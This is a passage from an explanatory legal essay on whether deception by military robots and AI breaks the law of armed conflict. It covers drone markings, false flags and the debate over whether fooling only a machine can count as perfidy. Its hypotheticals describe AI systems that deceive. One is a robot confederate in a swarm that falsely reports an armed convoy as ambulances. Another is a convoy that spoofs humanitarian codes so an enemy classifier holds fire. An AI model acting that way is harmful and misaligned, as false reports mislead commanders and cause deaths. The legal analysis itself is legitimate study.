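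The rules also depend on where the robot operates. According to Henderson and colleagues, land vehicles need no markings, but a military aircraft must show its nationality and military character before it can lawfully take part in hostilities. They think the aircraft rule covers drones. A flying confederate would therefore have to display the deceiver's markings, which could reveal it to any team that checked. But markings on a three-gram drone would be invisible in flight, and the rule for small unarmed drones may be changing.

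A warship may fly a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire. Henderson and colleagues find that this rule helps little with unmanned craft that fight beyond visual range. They see no ban on disguising an armed drone as a bird, because animals have no special protection under the law of war.

The deceiver also chooses where the deceived robots go. If it led armed robots into a village and they opened fire, each side might blame the other. Kwik considers a similar problem in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, which discusses tricks against military AI where it is unclear which side has the attacker's legal duties. He proposes a model based on foreseeable harm. Under it, a deceiver that could foresee the shooting would struggle to avoid responsibility for it.

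### Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Perfidy requires the adversary to "believe" something, and lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a machine is enough. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber war, describes a case in which an attacker kills an official by sending false software to his pacemaker. The pacemaker accepts it as an update from a civilian manufacturer, and no person is deceived. Most of the manual's experts called this perfidy, but others disagreed.

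Price sides with the minority. He argues that software has no beliefs and only checks whether conditions are met. The rule exists to preserve trust between people, so that they still believe an offer of surrender, and he thinks armies should be responsible for securing their own systems. He admits that the distinction is awkward, because the same attack would have been perfidy if the official had tapped "accept" on his phone.

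Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, similarly thought it nearly impossible for an autonomous system to be deceived in the legal sense. Ten months later she argued the opposite with Samuel White and Kwik in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). In their example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles broadcasts humanitarian codes. The enemy's AI classifies it as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. They argue that this counts as relying on the signal, because the AI held back as the law required. If such tricks were lawful, armies would have a reason to build robots that ignored signals of protection.

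Price's answer is to extend the separate ban on misusing protective emblems, such as the red cross, to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. That ban applies whether or not anyone is harmed.

The dispute over whether deceiving only machines can be perfidy makes no difference for most confederates, because they pose as teammates, not protected persons. It could matter if a confederate in a surveillance swarm reported an armed convoy as ambulances, and the convoy then killed soldiers. The report might not use an emblem, so Price's wider emblem rule might not cover it. If a commander read the report and held fire, a person would have been deceived, and the attack could be perfidy on either view. If only machines handled the report, the answer would depend on how the dispute was resolved.

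### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol binds only states that have joined it, and the Lieber Institute article notes that Israel and the United States have not. Both must still follow customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Just Security, a legal website, reports universal agreement that customary law forbids killing or wounding by perfidy. The United States leaves capture out of its version of the rule, according to Price, so a false surrender used only to take prisoners would break the Protocol's rule but not the American one.

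The Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid treacherous killing and the improper use of an enemy's flag or insignia. According to the CCDCOE guide, it is unsettled whether the ban on misusing enemy emblems applies in civil wars.
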